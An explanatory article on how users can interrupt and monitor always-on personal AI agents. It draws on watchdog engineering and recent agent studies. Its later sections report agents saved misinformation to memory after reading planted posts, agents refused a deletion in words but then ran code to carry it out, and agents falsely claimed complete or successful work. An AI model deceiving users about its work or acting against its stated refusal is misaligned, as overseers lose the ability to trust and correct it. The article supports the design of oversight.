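# Interruptibility and watchdogs for always-on personal AI agents

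## What is an always-on personal agent, and what does interrupting it involve?

An always-on personal agent is a program built around a language model that acts for one person over weeks or months, using that person's email, calendar, files, browser and payment accounts. User messages, schedules and outside events can all start it, so it often works while the user is asleep or busy. Factories, railways and process plants have run machines unattended for far longer, and their engineers have developed devices that detect a fault, put the machine in a safe state and keep it there. How well those devices suit a personal agent depends on how the agent is built and what its user wants when they say "stop".

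### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email on its own. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to an agent framework, which is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and stores the results. The framework gives the model tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox", "open this web page" or "run this command". It also holds the credentials (passwords, access tokens and browser cookies) that let those tools into the user's accounts.

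These parts work in a loop. The framework sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and any earlier results. The model replies either with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request such as "archive message 212". The framework executes the call, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating until the job is done. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, writes that a chatbot can help draft an answer to a coworker's email, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out a reply and send it.

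*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in OpenClaw, an open-source framework that spread quickly in early 2026, and in similar systems that followed it. At the start of a session, OpenClaw loads several text files containing the agent's behavioural instructions, its persona, facts about its owner, its long-term knowledge and its list of background tasks. The agent can edit these files with its own tools, so it can write some of its own standing instructions.

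A side effect, meaning a change in the outside world such as a sent email or a payment, happens only when the framework executes a tool call. A user can therefore stop one in two ways. The first is to tell the model to stop, which works only if the model reads the message and acts on it. The second is to have the framework refuse to execute the call, which works whatever text the model produces, unless an earlier call has already started a program that runs by itself.

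### Asleep most of the time

An always-on agent seems to its user to be running all the time, but according to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026), it spends most of its time asleep. When an event arrives, the agent wakes, completes a task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. A run takes place within a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare's documentation for agents hosted on its platform, describes them as "durable identities, not always-on processes". Their stored data and schedules survive a restart, but variables in memory and open network requests do not. Killing the process stops most ordinary programs, but it may end only one run of an agent like this.

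Anthropic lists five parts that surround the loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox collects everything that might wake the agent, such as a new message, a scheduled task or a signal from another program. In Anthropic's design, each source sends its event to a small program that writes it to a durable list, usually a database table. A background worker reads the list, which also records the status of each event. If sources call the agent directly, two simultaneous events can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. The durable list protects the user's work but complicates stopping, because an event that was waiting when the user pressed stop may still be waiting when the worker starts again.

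Timers start agent runs at set times. In OpenClaw, the default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some login methods. A sample task file, digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, has the agent check for urgent mail every 30 minutes and scan the calendar every two hours.

Memory carries information from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the short-term context of the current session from long-term notes the agent keeps in files. When a session grows too long for the model, OpenClaw compresses the older turns into a summary, so an instruction the user gave on Monday ("never delete anything from my accountant") may reach Thursday's run as a paraphrase, or may not reach it at all.

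Permissions determine what the agent may do without the user's approval. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark is designed to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications, making purchases and submitting web forms. Finally, the outbox delivers the agent's work to the user. If the framework queues outgoing items before releasing them, the user has a chance to withdraw them, but a message cannot be withdrawn once a mail server has accepted it.

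### The products of late 2026

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are frameworks that people can set up themselves. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* describes a built-in scheduler and connections to more than 15 messaging platforms. The large companies sell finished services. Google has Gemini Spark, which it still labels experimental. Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026, and its *Introducing Muse* promises an agent that "takes tasks and projects off their plate". OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents built to handle everything". On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a recently bought television and starts a refund request once the user approves. Anthropic's Claude Cowork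 runs stored prompts hourly, daily or weekly with the user's connected tools, according to the consultancy HatchWorks, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces schedules for agents that outside developers build. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Take on Meta Muse and Grok Bot*, counts Grok Bot among the rivals. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, adds the start-up Instinct and Apple's new Siri, but considers Apple's AI not really at the agent stage.

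Where an agent runs affects how its user can interrupt it. The owner of an agent on a home computer can switch the computer off, which works even if the software doesn't respond. The drawback is that the agent may share that computer with the owner's files and signed-in accounts. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer hosted by Meta that holds both the agent and the user's data, and each dot has its own cloud computer. Users of Muse and dots can't physically switch off these machines, so they must rely on the vendor's controls and a working connection.

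Some products can run either on the user's own device or remotely. Hermes runs on a laptop, on a rented server or on a hosting service that hibernates when idle. Gemini Spark can work through the Chrome browser on the user's device, but if the user closes the device before a task is finished, Spark may continue in a remote browser, so closing the device may not stop the task. Google also warns that when a schedule runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop an unintended action.

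### Six meanings of "stop"

Suppose an agent runs every half hour to tidy an inbox by archiving newsletters, unsubscribing from mailing lists and answering meeting requests. At 9:00 it finds 200 unread messages. By 9:04 it has archived 60 newsletters, sent two replies and started submitting an unsubscribe form on a shop's website. The user sees this on their phone and wants the agent to stop, which could mean any of the following.

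| What the user may want | What it does to the inbox job | What it has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent makes no new tool calls but keeps its place, ready to go on with the next message | The framework's loop |
| Cancel the current action | The unsubscribe request fails to go through, if the shop has not yet processed it; the agent moves on to the next message | One tool call, and the shop's server |
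| End the run | The remaining messages stay as they are | The current session and its processes |
| Prevent the next run | Nothing wakes the agent at 9:30; the 9:00 run continues | The timers and the event inbox |
| Withdraw access | The mail provider refuses further requests; the run may continue and collect errors | The credentials |
| Undo | The 60 newsletters return to the inbox; the two replies remain sent | The record of past actions, and each outside service |

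Doing one of these does not do the others. If a user only ends the run, the agent will run again at 9:30, and if they only delete the schedule, the current run will continue through the rest of the mail. Someone in a hurry probably wants no further side effects, now or later, and that takes at least two separate operations.

The unsubscribe form is an in-flight action, meaning that the agent has started it but it has not yet taken effect. Whether the user can still cancel it depends on a few hundred milliseconds of timing and on a server the user does not control. The agent has already sent the two replies, so the user can only compensate, for instance by sending a third message that corrects them.

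Withdrawing access is the only one of the six operations that the mail provider enforces, so it can work even when the agent's own software has failed. But it does not block access to the shop's website, for which the agent may hold another credential. An agent may also look for another way to do a task when one is blocked. Google keeps several of these operations behind separate controls in Gemini Spark. Stopping the agent's browsing in Chrome does not cancel the task, and Gemini tries to find another way to continue, possibly with the remote browser or a different tool.

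### What can go wrong

Users sometimes stop an agent because they have changed their minds. More often they stop it because something has failed, and which safeguard might work depends on the kind of failure.

An agent's process can crash in the middle of a run, and developers have put much effort into recovering from this. Anthropic's engineers, for example, keep the session log outside the framework, so that a new copy can read the log and resume from the last recorded event. The same arrangement can restart an agent after the user has deliberately killed its process, because recovery software can't easily distinguish this from a crash unless the user's decision is recorded somewhere the software checks.

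An agent can also hang, meaning that its process is still running but makes no progress, perhaps because a website never responds. A hang is hard to tell from a legitimate wait. For example, when a site asks for a sign-in, a Gemini Spark task in the remote browser halts until the user takes over, which could be hours later. An agent can also get stuck in a loop, repeating a step that doesn't succeed, such as searching for a message that does not exist. A looping agent looks active, and each call it makes costs money.

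An agent can also be active but wrong. It can start on time and make successful tool calls, yet archive or delete the wrong mail. An OpenClaw agent deleted mail from its user's inbox this way in February 2026. The timing of the agent's actions doesn't reveal the error. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a November 2026 article on the software site martinfowler.com, distinguishes this problem from crash recovery under the heading "Durable is not the same as correct".

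Hostile content can produce the same visible behavior. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. False claims can also mislead an agent without any hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues built a closed replica of Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for agents, planted misinformation there and let OpenClaw agents read it during their background work. The false claims misled the agents later in the same session at rates of up to 61%, and apparent agreement among other accounts was the strongest influence. Routine saving copied false claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and the claims influenced a later session at rates of up to 76%. These are the highest rates across the conditions tested, on a version of OpenClaw from January 2026, so they do not measure what a typical user faces.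 Still, some of the influence carried over into new sessions even when the researchers mixed the false posts with harmless ones. Ending a run would not have removed the false claims already saved in the agent's files.

Stopping an agent can leave work running or unfinished. Hermes can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are further agents with their own sessions, and OpenClaw distinguishes its main session from detached background work. Ending the main run does not by itself deal with these, or with a half-sorted folder, a draft without a recipient or a program that a tool call started an hour earlier.

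### Five terms from engineering, and one false friend

Engineers of unattended machines have names for the safeguards they use against such failures. A watchdog is a separate timer or monitor that takes corrective action, often a restart, when a system fails to show that it is healthy. A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that a component has failed or lost contact. A safe state is the condition a system enters when it fails or is stopped, chosen because it causes the least harm; a railway signal, for example, turns red. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents an action until a stated condition holds; a microwave oven, for instance, will not heat with its door open. A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it.

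Makers of agents use "heartbeat" to mean a scheduled wake-up that gives the agent work to do. Unlike the heartbeat that a watchdog monitors, it doesn't require an independent component to listen for it or act when it stops. In OpenClaw, a heartbeat is a periodic turn in the agent's main session, in which the model looks for anything that needs attention. Hermes has a similar command, which Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes as a recurring instruction that fires whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed.

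An engineer's heartbeat monitor treats a missing signal as a fault, whereas an OpenClaw user normally hears nothing when the agent has nothing to report. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent wakes, finds nothing, and produces a fixed acknowledgement, which the software hides from the user by default. A user who has heard nothing all day therefore cannot tell whether the agent had nothing to report or had crashed.

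## How do watchdogs and heartbeats detect a failed machine?

Engineers design machines to send a signal at regular intervals while healthy, so a missing signal suggests a failure. The signal goes to a watchdog timer within the same computer, or to another computer as a heartbeat message.

### The countdown

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually built in hardware, that counts down from a preset value to zero. Working software regularly resets the counter to that value, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the software hangs and the kicks stop, the counter reaches zero and the hardware reboots the computer. *Proper watchdog timer use* (Koopman, 2014) compares this to asking a teenager on a date to call home every couple of hours.

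A machine that can hurt someone also needs a safe state during the reboot. When the watchdog on the 2005 Toyota Camry's throttle computer expires, the hardware also cuts the signals that drive the throttle motor, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). Some machines should stay off until a technician has looked at them. In *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, Ganssle (2011) recalls a gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. When its software crashed, the watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radiation source, but the crashed program kept running and reopened the shutter while an executive's head was in the beam. A hardware latch can prevent this by stopping the machine from leaving its safe state automatically, according to a safety engineer commenting on Koopman's article.

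Clementine, an American spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994, did not use its processor's built-in watchdog. Its software was supposed to limit how long the thrusters could fire. That May, the software apparently hung with one or more thrusters firing, and the time limit failed with it. Ganssle reports that controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then the spacecraft had almost no fuel left and could not make its planned visit to an asteroid. A stop message sent to a hung agent would fail in the same way as those software resets.

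### Stronger watchdogs

A simple watchdog detects a complete stall, but it can miss a program that has crashed into a tight loop and kicks the timer thousands of times a second. A windowed watchdog treats a kick that comes too early or too late as a failure. Analog Devices' *Windowed Watchdog Enhances µP Supervisors* describes chips that work this way. Ganssle argues that a crashed program will probably speed up or slow down, so its kicks are unlikely to fall within the allowed window. In Compliance's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (2026) describes windowed watchdogs that tolerate an occasional mistimed kick and reboot the computer only when errors accumulate.

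A program can also kick the watchdog at the right moments while skipping some of its work. A question-and-answer watchdog sends the processor a number, and the processor must run a set calculation on it and return the result within the time window. Developers can spread the steps of the calculation across the program, so that the sequence of answers is right only if the code runs in the right order. This catches skipped steps and faulty arithmetic. In Compliance describes one version that sends four questions in a row and says engineers often use such designs where safety requirements are highest.

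A watchdog built into the processor may also depend on the parts it is supposed to check. If the watchdog and processor share a clock and it stops, the countdown stops too. Runaway code may also change the watchdog's settings or disable it. An external watchdog is a separate chip with its own clock and, ideally, its own power supply, so it can still act when the processor cannot.

A multistage watchdog escalates its response. In Compliance gives an example in which the first stage restarts part of the system after 100 milliseconds and the second cuts the power after 500 milliseconds. The first stage can also let the software record what went wrong. Ganssle distrusts that step because the code that saves the record runs on a processor that has just failed. A second stage that doesn't depend on the processor still works if that code fails.

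Even the question-and-answer design checks only how a program runs, and a program can run correctly on bad data. Ganssle warns that no watchdog detects corrupted data unless the corruption disrupts the program's execution.

### Every task must check in

Most embedded computers run several tasks, which are small programs that take turns on one processor. One task can stop while the others keep running, so it matters which part of the software resets the watchdog timer.

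The classic mistake is to kick it from a timer interrupt. An interrupt is a hardware signal that makes the processor drop what it is doing and run a short routine. The routine for a timer interrupt runs at fixed intervals, even if every task has died:

```
every 10 ms, on the timer interrupt:
    kick_watchdog()
```

The remedy is to make every task check in before anything kicks the watchdog:

```
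each task, after completing a cycle of work:
    checked_in[this_task] = true

monitor, every 10 ms:
    if every task has checked in:
        set all entries of checked_in to false
        kick_watchdog()
    otherwise:
        do nothing
```

If one task stops running, its entry stays false, the monitor stops kicking the watchdog, and the watchdog timer runs out. The monitor can run on a timer interrupt, but Microchip's *Intended Use of the Watchdog* allows kicks from an interrupt routine only if the routine first checks flags from the rest of the software.

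Koopman also warns against relying on the lowest-priority task to kick the watchdog. Although that task runs only when the others have finished, its kicks don't prove that they are all keeping up. A dead task uses no processor time, so when a high-priority task dies, the lowest-priority task gets more chances to run and kick.

Koopman recommends a timeout slightly longer than the period of the slowest task. If a task should run every 5 milliseconds and the timer allows 800, the task can be 795 milliseconds late before the watchdog reacts. A yes-or-no flag still doesn't show how often the faster tasks ran, so Ganssle has each task add one to a counter and sets a minimum and maximum for each count. A task that should start every 50 milliseconds, for example, should have a count of about 20 after one second. For tasks with irregular timing, developers can run the product's tests for a day or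 a week and base the limits on the counts they observe.

An agent framework can have the same fault. One part of it may receive messages while others run the timers, call the model and deliver finished work. Many online services report their health through a small web page that returns "OK". If the part that receives messages also serves this page, the page will keep returning "OK" after the part that calls the model has hung. To avoid this, each part should check in after every pass through its own loop, even if it found nothing to do.

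### Mars Pathfinder

Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander, reached Mars in July 1997 and soon began rebooting itself. The leader of its software team explained why in *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997). The tasks on its single processor had different priorities, and some of them shared a lock, a marker that only one task can hold at a time. The failure went as follows:

1. A low-priority task that collected weather data took the lock.
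2. Medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it could release the lock.
3. A high-priority task that distributed data needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task could not finish and release the lock.
5. A scheduling task, which ran eight times a second, found that the data distribution had not finished and triggered a reboot.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because an urgent task waits for less urgent ones. *Mars Rover Experience with Threads* attributes the reboots to a watchdog timer, but Reeves describes one task checking whether another had met its deadline.

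Each reboot preserved the data already collected but postponed the rest of that day's activities. Rebooting didn't fix the cause, so the fault came back. To find the cause, the team repeated the lander's activities in a laboratory with a detailed event recorder on, and reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours. They then sent the lander a software change that turned on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it.

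The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it. They had tested up to the highest data rates they expected, and the rates on Mars were higher. The deadline check and the reboots kept the mission going until the engineers understood the fault, but they needed the event recorder to fix it.

### The Toyota watchdog dispute

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped down a motorway exit in Oklahoma and hit an embankment, killing the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, and injuring the driver, Jean Bookout. The plaintiffs in Bookout v. Toyota blamed the throttle software, while Toyota blamed driver error. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, reports that the jury awarded $3 million in October 2013 and that Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

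Barr, the plaintiffs' software expert, had studied the source code for about 18 months. In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he told the court that the engine computer ran 24 tasks and that a timer interrupt kicked its watchdog, which is the classic mistake described above. He also said that the design could let the car malfunction for up to 1.5 seconds when the processor was overloaded, and that the software discarded most error codes from the operating system.

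Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog detected one death. In 15 cases, nothing detected the death in at least one vehicle test. In the other eight, the engine stalled or another safeguard intervened, sometimes only after the driver moved a pedal. Barr concluded that the death of one task, which the court called Task X, had more likely than not caused the crash. Task X controlled the throttle and contained many of the safeguards against throttle faults, so both could fail together. Barr could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because the software kept no record of such failures.

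NASA had reached a different result in a study released in February 2011. Its engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and tested six cars whose owners had reported unintended acceleration. They found no electronic cause for the large throttle openings that owners described and did not consider one likely, but wrote that the absence of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The U.S. Department of Transportation went further when it released the study, quoting Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

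NASA and Barr also disagree about what reset the watchdog. NASA wrote that the lowest-priority task did, not a timer interrupt. Either design can miss the death of a higher-priority task, although the one NASA described should at least detect a processor too busy to run its lowest-priority task. NASA also believed that the car's memory hardware corrected certain errors. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, says that it did not, and that NASA had apparently relied on information from Toyota.

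Koopman and Barr both testified for the plaintiffs, but the list of task deaths draws partly on vehicle tests by Toyota's own expert, so the gap in the watchdog is hard to dismiss. It is much less certain that the gap caused the crash. Toyota's expert argued that no realistic fault explained the crash and that other safeguards would catch any realistic failure. The jury decided only what was more likely than not, and Toyota continued to deny that its throttle system was flawed.

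### Heartbeats between machines

Two computers can watch each other by exchanging heartbeats. On a single circuit board, the receiver can simply reboot the sender when the messages stop, as Ganssle suggests, because a message takes a predictable time to arrive. A network is less predictable. If a monitor hears nothing from an agent's computer for 30 seconds, the computer may have crashed, but it may also be overloaded, or the network may have delayed or lost its messages. Without a known limit on these delays, silence can't distinguish a dead machine from a slow one. (Silence in the other direction can be a signal too: many spacecraft switch to a backup plan if they hear no command from Earth for long enough.)

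Two computer scientists, Chandra and Toueg, gave this problem a precise form in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996). A failure detector is a component that lists the machines it suspects of having crashed. Chandra and Toueg judge it by two properties:

- **Completeness** concerns missed failures. In its strong form, every working machine eventually suspects every crashed machine, and does so permanently.
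- **Accuracy** concerns false alarms. In its strong form, no machine suspects another before it has crashed.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a detector that suspects every machine is complete and one that suspects none is accurate. Heartbeats with a timeout give completeness because a crashed machine stays silent and every timeout eventually runs out. Accuracy is harder, so Chandra and Toueg also define a weaker form that allows false alarms at first but requires them to stop eventually. A monitor can achieve this by lengthening its timeout each time a suspected machine turns out to be alive. If network delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout eventually exceeds it, but without a limit the false alarms may never stop.

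These definitions don't specify how long "eventually" is, so an engineer still has to choose a timeout. Suppose an agent's computer sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and each has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. The monitor allows one extra second for delivery and raises an alarm after a chosen number of heartbeats in a row go missing. With 8,640 heartbeats a day, two in a row go missing about 8,640 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.86 times a day, or six times a week.

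| Missing heartbeats before an alarm | Longest delay in noticing a crash | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 seconds | About 86 a day |
| 2 | 21 seconds | About 6 a week |
| 3 | 31 seconds | About 3 a year |
| 4 | 41 seconds | About 1 in 32 years |

Waiting for one more missed heartbeat adds 10 seconds to the delay and makes false alarms about 100 times rarer. The improvement is smaller on real networks, because losses come in clusters. A two-minute restart of a home router loses about 12 heartbeats in a row, which would set off every alarm in the table. The delay also grows with the interval between heartbeats. If an agent signals only when it wakes, every 30 minutes, waiting for three missed signals takes an hour and a half. A framework that stays active between the agent's runs can signal much more often, but its heartbeats then show only that the framework itself is working.

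How much a false alarm matters depends on the response. A notification only briefly distracts the user. But if the monitor starts a replacement agent when the original is still running and has only lost contact with the monitor, both agents may answer the same email.

### When to stop restarting

When a monitor detects a failure on an ordinary computer, a supervisor determines whether to restart the failed program. A supervisor is a program that starts other programs and watches them. Three widely used supervisors follow different rules for restarts.

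Erlang is a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges. Its supervisors restart a failed process immediately, but only up to a limit, which by default is one restart in five seconds. If a process exceeds the limit, the supervisor shuts down all the processes it supervises and then itself. The supervisor above it can then restart the whole group or shut down in turn. Repeated crashes suggest a fault outside the process that crashed, so a larger part of the system may need restarting.

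On most Linux computers, systemd starts and supervises background services, which can include an agent framework. It can also act as a watchdog, killing a service that fails to send it a message in time. If the administrator has turned on automatic restarts, systemd by default waits a tenth of a second before each one and stops after five starts within 10 seconds. If a service crashes instantly, it reaches this limit in about half a second, but one that crashes every three seconds never reaches it and restarts indefinitely.

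Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, normally keeps restarting a failed program no matter how many times it crashes. By long-standing default, the delay between restarts begins at 10 seconds and doubles after each crash, up to five minutes. The growing delay gives a broken database or network time to recover and limits the load from repeated attempts.

Automatic restarts can hide a fault. QNX's *Software watchdog* says it is an advantage that operators may never notice a quick partial restart, as long as the system saves a record for its developers. Without that record, developers may never look for the cause. Ganssle describes a product whose customers complained that it had become slow. A faulty connection was crashing its software up to several thousand times a second, and the watchdog restarted it each time with no visible sign. Koopman advises engineers to record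 every watchdog reset and find its cause.

Restarting can also make a fault worse. The Kubernetes documentation warns that badly designed health checks can spread a failure when the supervisor restarts an overloaded program for responding too slowly and its work then overloads the remaining copies. For a personal agent, the greater danger is repeated side effects. If an agent sends an email, crashes before recording it, and does the same after every restart, the default Kubernetes delays would allow about 100 copies of the email in an eight-hour night.

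A supervisor may restart an agent that its user meant to stop, depending on how the user stopped it. For example, systemd leaves a service down if the user stops it with systemd's own stop command. But if the user forcibly kills the process, systemd treats this as a crash and restarts the service if automatic restarts are on.

Murphy and Barr (*Embedded Systems Programming*, 2001) recommend counting resets and stopping after a fixed number, because failed hardware could otherwise keep a system rebooting forever. *In Compliance* magazine describes a less drastic option, which is to start the computer in a safe mode after too many resets in a row. An agent framework could do the same by starting without the tools that send, buy or delete, and telling the user why.

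## Can a watchdog recognise an agent that runs but does the wrong thing?

A monitor can check whether an agent is alive, whether it is making progress, and whether it is doing what its user asked. The inbox agent would pass only the first check if it searched endlessly for a missing message. It would pass the first two but fail the third if it archived the accountant's invoices along with the newsletters.

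| Check | What a monitor can observe | A fault that passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | The process exists and heartbeats arrive | The endless search |
| Making progress | New results, changed files or mail, normal use of time and money | The archived invoices |
| Doing what the user asked | The agent's actions, compared with the request | A breach of a wish the user never stated |

A classic watchdog checks only whether a program is running, or at most whether its code runs in the right order and at the right pace. An engineer can specify how often each task in a throttle controller must run, but a user who says "tidy my inbox" has not specified which messages matter, so the watchdog has no standard to check the agent's work against.

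### Is the agent alive?

A crashed agent can't report its own crash. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes how this problem was handled in Pupavision, a small computer with a camera that photographs developing fruit flies every ten minutes. A coding agent on the same computer maintains the software. In an early version, the capture program took pictures from a live-video service. Unrelated work on a dashboard stopped that service, nothing restarted the capture, and the experiment lost 51 hours of data before anyone noticed.

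The team then moved the capture into a separate program that runs without the agent and restarts automatically. They also added an external heartbeat, in which another service messages the researcher's phone if regular check-ins stop. In a run that began on June 5, 2026, the instrument stored about 3,580 pictures in 26 days, or 96% of the 3,744 scheduled. The capture continued during the 11 days when the agent was logged out.

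The capture program sends the check-ins, so they show that the camera is working but provide no information about the agent. That is enough for an instrument whose essential job is simple enough for an ordinary program. Few of a personal agent's jobs are that simple, so its monitor also has to watch the agent.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses heartbeats to monitor several agents that run a smart home from separate machines. The lead agent marks another as unresponsive when its heartbeats are missing for two consecutive intervals (60 seconds by default). The server that carries their messages also announces unexpected disconnections. The design assumes that agents fail by crashing and are otherwise honest. In one demonstration, however, one of five attempts failed because a phone agent mistook one app's icon for another, an error that heartbeats could not have revealed.

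A liveness check can also examine the wrong part of the software. OpenClaw locks a session's file while it works on that session. If a call to the model never returned, perhaps because the account had reached its quota, the lock stayed in place. OpenClaw's cleanup for abandoned locks tested whether the process that owned the lock was alive. The owner was OpenClaw's own central process, so the test always passed. The fix adds a timer that checks all locks every 60 seconds and releases any more than five minutes old.

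### Slow or stuck?

The timeout for a throttle task can be a few milliseconds because the task always takes about the same time. Model calls vary far more. In HearthNet, each call typically took one to five seconds. A model that reads a long document or works through a hard problem can produce no output for minutes.

NanoClaw, a relative of OpenClaw that runs each agent in a container (an isolated environment on the host computer), uses two timers. It kills a container that shows no activity within 60 seconds of taking a message, or for 30 minutes at any other point. According to its troubleshooting guide, the longer timer can kill a container while a slow model is still working normally.

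After such a false alarm, NanoClaw retries the interrupted message in a new container, waiting longer before each attempt, and marks it as failed after five tries. If the message always needs more time than the timer allows, the watchdog stops every attempt. Messages that arrived while the agent was working already count as done, so NanoClaw does not retry them. The guide recommends a longer timer, but the watchdog then takes longer to detect a real hang. NanoClaw extends its timers automatically when the agent declares that a command will take a long time, so the watchdog partly relies on the agent it is watching.

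A watchdog can also time the gaps between signs of progress and ignore the total duration. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes agent software that tries to resume interrupted work and gives up after five minutes without progress. It continues as long as new text or tool results keep appearing, because the separate limit on runaway work is off by default. An agent that keeps producing useless output can therefore run until the developer's own limits stop it.

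### Is it making progress?

The crudest progress check looks for any activity. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, part of a tool that runs coding agents, checks whether an agent's session log is still growing. This distinguishes a dead agent from a working one without relying on what the agent writes about itself, but a looping agent also passes the check because it adds to its log with every repetition.

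Loop detectors look for repeated tool calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that reduces each call's name and arguments to a short fingerprint and compares it with those of the last 20 calls. The paper reports that this catches a stuck agent, such as one that keeps trying to read a missing file, within three repetitions. Limits on the number of steps took much longer to catch one.

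Some repetition is legitimate, for example when an agent checks every few seconds whether a download has finished. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a design that allows more repetition and also compares results. It warns after 10 identical calls and blocks them after 20 if the results haven't changed either. It can also recognise an agent that alternates between two calls without making progress. OpenClaw leaves this detector off by default, on the grounds that the strongest models rarely need it. A smaller guard stays on and ends the run after three identical calls with identical results if OpenClaw has just compressed a session that outgrew the model's context limit.

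OpenClaw counts repetitions only within a run, so routine checks repeated across scheduled wake-ups don't set off the detector. But an agent that runs every half hour and sends the same unwanted reminder once per run can send it 48 times a day without reaching the threshold.

Budgets for steps, time or money can catch loops that fingerprints miss, such as when an agent rewords its search each time. A budget used to detect faults should be based on what the job normally takes, much as Ganssle bases the limits for software tasks on counts from test runs. If the inbox job usually takes 40 calls, a run that reaches 200 is worth checking even if the user can afford it.

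An unusually short run can be suspicious too, but call counts are an unreliable guide. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that failed at tasks in simulated email, calendar, payment and shopping apps. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls on average, against 37 for those that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made more calls, averaging 51 against 34.

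A budget also has to cover the part of the program that repeats. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Popular frameworks offer such limits, but developers leave them out, set them badly or put them in the wrong place. One program kept calling the model for as long as the model kept requesting web searches, because its command to break out of the loop ended only a smaller loop inside it. The search covers only faults visible in the code, so it can't count agents that act aimlessly inside a properly written loop.

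In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) looked for loops in running agents. They say an agent has an "operational hallucination" when it keeps acting as if its work were unfinished or its situation had changed. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four tasks with at most ten turns each, and counted three identical tool calls in a row as a loop.

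One of the seven models looped on a harmless task, computing an average profit from a file. In the paper's example, the agent found the right answer early and recomputed it until it ran out of turns. Three models looped when the user asked them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Two other tasks put moral pressure on the agent to make a forbidden change, such as moving a patient up a waiting list to save a child, and 5 of the 14 attempts at these tasks ended in loops. These results show that loops occur even without a technical fault, but they don't show how common loops are today, because each model tried each task only once and the models are now old.

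### What the agent reports about itself

An agent can say one thing and do another, so asking it whether all is well is an unreliable check. Yu and colleagues also measured what they call safety drift, in which an agent refuses a request in words and then carries on with it. Four of the seven models did this on the deletion task. In one case the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The scoring rules counted any tool call on this task as a failure, even one that only read the file, so fewer than four models may have tried to delete anything. A monitor that read only the refusals would still have missed the tool calls.

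Reports of finished work are no more dependable. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review and compared their final reports with the record of their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, there was at least one file from which the agent had not read a single distinctive line. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the prompt asked the agent to say what its review covered. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

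A report can also be accurate about each step but wrong about the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". It had uploaded them to a new branch of the main project instead of the requested branch in someone else's copy. Of the false claims in that study, 69.3% overstated the agent's success.

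In the simulated apps that Advani studied, agents that reported a status claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs, although the models were from GPT-4o's generation or earlier. With newer models in simulated customer service, false claims of success made up nearly half of all failures at an airline and a shop, but only 3% at a telephone company, where the simulated customer could check independently whether the problem was gone. Advani cautions that a single example can't show that this check made the difference, but that explanation fits the other evidence.

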